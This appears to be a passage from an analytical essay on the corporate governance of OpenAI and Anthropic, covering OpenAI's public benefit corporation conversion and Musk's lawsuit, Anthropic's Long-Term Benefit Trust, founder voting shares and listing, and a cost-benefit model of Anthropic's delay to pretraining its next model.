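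The most important concession addresses the critics' point about duties. On safety and security, the PBC's directors must put the mission first and ignore investors' interests. On everything else, they have the ordinary duty to balance competing interests. If delaying a model by six months would cost the company $5 billion, the directors must ignore that loss if the delay is a safety decision, but weigh it against the mission if it is a commercial one. This classification therefore matters a great deal. Releasing a dangerous model is clearly a safety decision, but how much computing power to give safety research, or how fast to train the next system, could be argued either way.

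For safety decisions, this arrangement partly answers Bainbridge's objection to boards with several masters, since it gives directors one goal and requires them to disregard the others. But progress toward that goal is much harder to measure than profit. According to Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Foundation has also appointed all but one of its own directors to the PBC's board. They criticize the Foundation's power as a danger to investors. The overlap between the boards could also endanger the mission, because directors who have just approved a product on the company's board may be slow to overrule themselves on the Foundation's.

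In the conversion, the Foundation received about 26 percent of the company, a stake worth roughly $130 billion according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025). Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. Bartlett called it unusual for a minority holder to oversee the whole company.

Investors' returns are no longer capped, and whether the Foundation gained or lost from the trade depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Suppose capped investors and staff could have received at most $1 trillion under the old terms. In a simplified version of the old structure, the Foundation would have received nothing until they had been paid that amount, and everything after that. With a constant 26 percent stake, it now receives 26 percent of all payouts. The two structures give the Foundation the same amount if total payouts are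 about $1.35 trillion, or 1.35 times the maximum for capped investors and staff. If OpenAI pays out $800 billion, the Foundation gets $208 billion instead of nothing. If OpenAI pays out $5 trillion, the Foundation gets $1.3 trillion instead of $4 trillion.

So the new terms are better for the Foundation unless OpenAI becomes enormously profitable. But the cap was meant for that case, to keep investors from owning most of the wealth if AGI transformed the economy. The Foundation also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years, which would return some of that wealth to it.

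### The inverted benefit corporation

In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (abstract on LexBlog), Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues that OpenAI has used the benefit corporation backwards. Legislators designed the form for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, but OpenAI began with one and adopted the form to legitimize profit.

When a business adds a mission, the statute shields directors who give up some profit for the public, but Goldblatt argues that the reversal at OpenAI means it shields directors who give up some of the mission for profit. A provision of Delaware law that lets a charter protect directors from paying damages would then cover the decisions that most need policing in a mission-driven company. And because the mission is broad and profit is now a legitimate aim, nobody has a benchmark for testing how directors balance the two. Bainbridge makes a similar point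 about benchmarks, although he wants to protect shareholders and Goldblatt wants to protect the mission.

OpenAI's strongest answer to Bainbridge is its rule that safety decisions must ignore investors, because directors then don't have to balance investors' interests against safety. Goldblatt grants that the structure creates real friction but thinks it "fires on the wrong triggers." Commercial pressure can build for years without producing a decision that the Foundation's committee must review. A government can also compel a company to act, or an executive can act without consulting any board.

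Goldblatt tests this against a confrontation between Anthropic and the Department of Defense in February 2026. Anthropic resisted the government's demands at great commercial risk. OpenAI, which had more elaborate controls, did not visibly resist. Goldblatt concludes that the difference came from the leaders' conviction rather than the companies' corporate form. Two companies in one dispute are weak evidence for that, and OpenAI may have objected in private. The example still shows that a company can have strong formal protections for its mission and not use them. Goldblatt sees some value in structure because it can make a failure visible and damaging, which gives outsiders a reason to respond.

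### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it money in its early years and later sued it. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed his main claims to go forward. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026) lists among them fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, the claim that OpenAI had misused assets given for a charitable purpose. She also let him pursue Microsoft for aiding a breach of fiduciary duty but dismissed his claim that Microsoft had interfered with a contract.

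On May 18, 2026, nine jurors in Oakland, California, took less than two hours to reject Musk's lawsuit. He had sought $150 billion, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). The case might have shown whether a donor can enforce a nonprofit's mission when the attorneys general have chosen to settle. It did not test Bainbridge's rule, because Musk was not suing as a shareholder who wanted higher returns.

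OpenAI won, but as Murray and Andhov (2026) stress in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, the jury did not rule on whether the company had strayed from its founding mission, or on whether Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had enriched themselves. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit governance, says in Tufts Now's *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?* (2026) that the larger question of how the public can hold AI companies accountable remains open. For now, the attorneys general are the main enforcers. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in September 2026 that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

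### The delayed listing

OpenAI filed for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026). In September Altman ruled out a listing that year. "Given everything happening with safety," he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). In November Brockman said he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026).

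OpenAI may have had reasons besides safety to delay its IPO. On December 1, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* reported that the company was seeking no more than $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than OpenAI had hoped.

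Buyers of the listed shares will have no say in who sits on the board as long as the Foundation appoints every director. Shareholders with at least $2 million of stock could sue over how the board balances its duties, but they would have little ground to challenge safety decisions, in which the directors must disregard shareholders' interests. Fried told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if this structure prevents the company from listing at a reasonable valuation. The attorneys general would then have to decide whether to keep the conditions they had negotiated for the mission, knowing that investors would pay more for the company without those conditions.

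## Anthropic's trust, founders' votes and stock market listing

Anthropic listed before OpenAI, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. A day later, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. The buyers own a share of any future profits but have almost no say in who runs the company.

### Who decides what

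Anthropic is a Delaware PBC. Its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) filed on October 26, gives its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity." Its 2021 charter, which Willison (2026) quotes, gave the aim as humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement." A board could justify fast or slow development under either wording, so it matters a great deal who picks the board.

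The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors through a single Class T share, which pays nothing. The trust has five seats, and its trustees elect their own successors and may not directly hold company stock. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees in office at the time of the filing: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

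The trust's majority on Anthropic's board depends on a seat it does not fully control. According to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself, and other shareholders elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent before that director can join or leave, and the founders will probably control the committee.

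Anthropic's seven founders own a company that holds the only Class F share. That share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters outside the trust's control, however many new shares Anthropic issues. If no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no end date. Anthropic warns buyers of its Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote.

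The table below draws on the prospectus and on two readings of the filing, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) and Sharma's *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026).

| Decision | Who makes it |
| --- | --- |
| Three board seats | The trust |
| Three other board seats | The founders, who can outvote all other shareholders |
| The seventh seat | The trust nominates; the nominating committee must consent |
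| Most other shareholder votes | The founders |
| Overruling the trust | The founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz |
| Whether a model's risks are acceptable | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases the board and the trust must also approve, according to Sharma |

### Agents without principals

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (May 2026), Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians, who can override a company's investors, are dangerous to those investors and sometimes to the mission. They call guardians "agents without principals, answerable to nobody but themselves," because guardians are supposed to act for society, which can't judge their work or dismiss them the way a client can with a lawyer or fund manager.

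A board can align its chief executive with shareholders by paying in stock, because the share price roughly measures what shareholders want. Pay cannot align trustees with Anthropic's mission, because nobody has a comparable measure of benefit to humanity and stock would reward trustees for profit they may need to sacrifice. Anthropic therefore has to rely on the trustees' own judgment and conscience.

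Most critics expect guardians to do too little, because the company depends on investors, business partners, founders and employees who own stock. Fried and Reiter agree that this could happen but add that guardians may also do too much. They are most concerned about what they call "double trouble," in which guardians hurt investors and also set back their own cause.

Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to give it a separate board, led by independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission, while Unilever kept control of operations and finance. The two sides settled their disputes in private for about twenty years. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the license of the company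 that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel.

Counterboycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever securities. Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), though other events could also have moved the share price in that time. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, so the directors had brought about the outcome they were trying to prevent.

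Fried and Reiter count OpenAI's 2023 crisis as a second case, because the directors endangered investors and lost their seats, and safety-minded researchers later left. This assumes that the directors fired Altman for safety reasons, but Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust. Ben & Jerry's is the clearer failure, but its directors could make an announcement without being able to control sales, so the case is as much evidence against splitting power over one business as against guardians. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

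Fried and Reiter know of no other company with such a sharp built-in conflict between its mission and its outside investors. Patagonia and Bosch also have mission-driven owners but no outside investors. A foundation controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk, which does have outside investors, but the foundation's aims are close to theirs.

### Whether the kill switch survived

Fried and Reiter considered Anthropic's arrangement safer than the other two because of what they call a kill switch, which lets a supermajority of stockholders remove the trust's power. Fried told Gioino that he expected trustees to back off if investors strongly disliked their plans, because the trustees would not want to lose their positions. Fried and Reiter concede that the same threat makes trustees less able to protect the mission.

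The trust's designers meant it to work this way. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the outside lawyers who drafted the trust describe the stockholders' vote as a failsafe against the trustees and the arrangement as a modest experiment. They write that the trust's power would begin with one director out of five and grow to a majority as time passed or the company raised more money.

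Anthropic makes a broader defense in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, arguing that the trust makes directors accountable for considering the public's interest, which PBC status only permits them to do. Directors who neglect the mission can lose their seats. This is a good answer to the charge that nobody oversees the directors, but it leaves open who oversees the trustees.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raises the opposite worry, that a few large investors such as Amazon and Google might form the supermajority by themselves. The new share structure makes that much less likely because both companies now hold Class N stock, which has no votes except where the law requires them.

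In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) wrote that as of early October 2026 the company's charter gave shareholders no way to override the trust, and inferred that this power must lie in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published. Anthropic filed that agreement with its prospectus later that month. Mowshowitz then concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' votes apparently come from Class E stock, which Anthropic created for staff other than the founders and which carries votes on only a few matters.

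So the kill switch appears to have survived, but insiders now control it. Buyers of Class A stock cannot use it against the founders' wishes, which removes much of the protection that Fried and Reiter valued. Founders and employees with stock care about the share price, but they are also among the groups that critics expect to press guardians into doing too little. Anthropic's staff can vote, whereas OpenAI's had to threaten to quit to reverse their board's decision. By Fried and Reiter's reasoning, Anthropic's trustees are now more likely to be too timid than too bold.

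### Several masters, or none

Bainbridge worries about directors who serve several groups at once, and his remedy is to give them a single goal. Fried and Reiter worry about guardians who answer to no one. They care more about who can fire whom than about the goal, and their kill switch leaves the goal as vague as before.

Their test is awkward for Bainbridge too, since shareholders rarely replace the powerful board he defends. A supporter could reply that ordinary directors usually own stock and can follow its price, so they have some reason to serve shareholders even when they are unlikely to be replaced. Anthropic's trustees lack that incentive by design. They also face the problem of serving several masters, because Anthropic created the trust to ensure that the company balances its goals responsibly, and neither the trustees nor the directors have fixed weights for those goals.

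Bainbridge wants the board to hold the final power, but Anthropic's directors depend on trustees or founders for their seats. The company therefore differs from his model of director primacy, though it can resemble an extreme version of it because outside shareholders have no realistic way to vote out the board. Two founders are also senior managers: Dario Amodei is chief executive, and Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. Managers therefore help choose some of the directors who supervise them. Founder control of this kind is common among technology companies, but it differs from control by a board that others cannot easily pressure.

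The founders' own holdings partly make up for the lack of a single goal. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offering price, and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5 percent of the company. This implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, worth $1.4 trillion, of which the founders together would own about 10 percent. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. The founders would then together own about 2 percent of the company but still cast 50.1 percent of the votes, so they would lose very little themselves by giving up other shareholders' profits. That would make them freer to put the mission first, but also to make mistakes.

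### The delay to pretraining

On November 30, 2026, ten days after the share sale closed, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns general skills from vast amounts of data. The delay is to last at least six weeks, until January, while the company improves security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

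Suppose the delay costs shareholders *c* in lost profit and lowers the probability of a disaster, such as the theft of a dangerous model, by *p*. Let *L* be the disaster's cost to shareholders and *H* its cost to everyone else. An ordinary corporation's directors should delay if *pL* is greater than *c*. A PBC's directors must also count harm to outsiders, so they should delay if *p*(*L* + *wH*) is greater than *c*, where *w* is the weight they put on a dollar of that harm.

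Suppose the delay costs $10 billion and a disaster would wipe out half the company's value, or $700 billion. If the delay makes the disaster 2 percentage points less likely, it saves shareholders $14 billion on average, and directors should delay under either duty. If it lowers the probability by only half a point, it saves shareholders $3.5 billion on average, and an ordinary board that believed these figures should start training on time. If the disaster would also cost outsiders $3 trillion, that half-point reduction saves them $15 billion on average, so a PBC's board should delay if it values a dollar of outsiders' losses at more than about 43 cents of shareholders' losses.

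The two duties therefore require different decisions when a delay is worthwhile for society but not for shareholders. Limited liability widens the gap because it caps *L* but not *H*.

The difference would be smaller in court. An ordinary board could argue that a stolen or unsafe model might ruin the business, and the business judgment rule would keep a judge from checking its calculations. The board would be legally vulnerable only if it admitted that the delay would cost shareholders more than it saved them, which is roughly the mistake Ford made. A PBC's board could openly admit this. But it could also set *w* at 0.2 and start training on time, and a court would probably accept that decision too.

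The actual delay looks easy to defend under either duty. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If that is right, most of the benefit must come from better security and alignment, which also protect shareholders. The delay does not test the trust either, because the chief executive announced it.

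### Who could stop the company

The trust would matter most if the founders wanted to release a model that the trustees thought was dangerous. Sharma explains that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing severe risks, leaves the final judgment on risk assessments to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. A risk report needs approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the risks other AI systems already pose.

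In other cases the trustees would have to work through the board. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees cannot make the directors' everyday decisions and might be unable to remove a majority of them. If the nominating committee protected the seventh director, the trustees could replace only three of the seven. OpenAI's Foundation has a stronger formal power because its safety committee can halt a release directly.

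Outsiders would have even less influence. Sharma reports that shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep that stake throughout the case. They can more easily challenge how the directors balance their duties, because Delaware's $2 million threshold for listed PBCs comes to about 24,100 shares at the offering price. But that suit would not address whether the trustees had done their job.

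Much therefore depends on who the trustees are. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing them was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The founders helped choose the first trustees, which may have brought in people committed to the mission but makes the trustees' independence harder to judge. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds support this view, and the trustees would presumably need outside technical advice to overrule the company's engineers on a model's risks.

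In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), Frazier and Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita discuss the prospectus and what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Tallarita wrote in a 2023 article on OpenAI, which Fried and Reiter cite, that even creative governance structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive" because AI companies need so much cash. He and Lucian Bebchuk had earlier argued that directors favor shareholders because investors appoint them and often tie their pay to the share price.

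Anthropic has taken most board appointments away from investors, but it still needs their money. Sharma advises boards to check that they can afford a pause before they need one. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. It can easily afford a six-week pause, but a pause of a year or two could force it to raise more money. Investors could refuse to provide it, even though they cannot outvote the founders.
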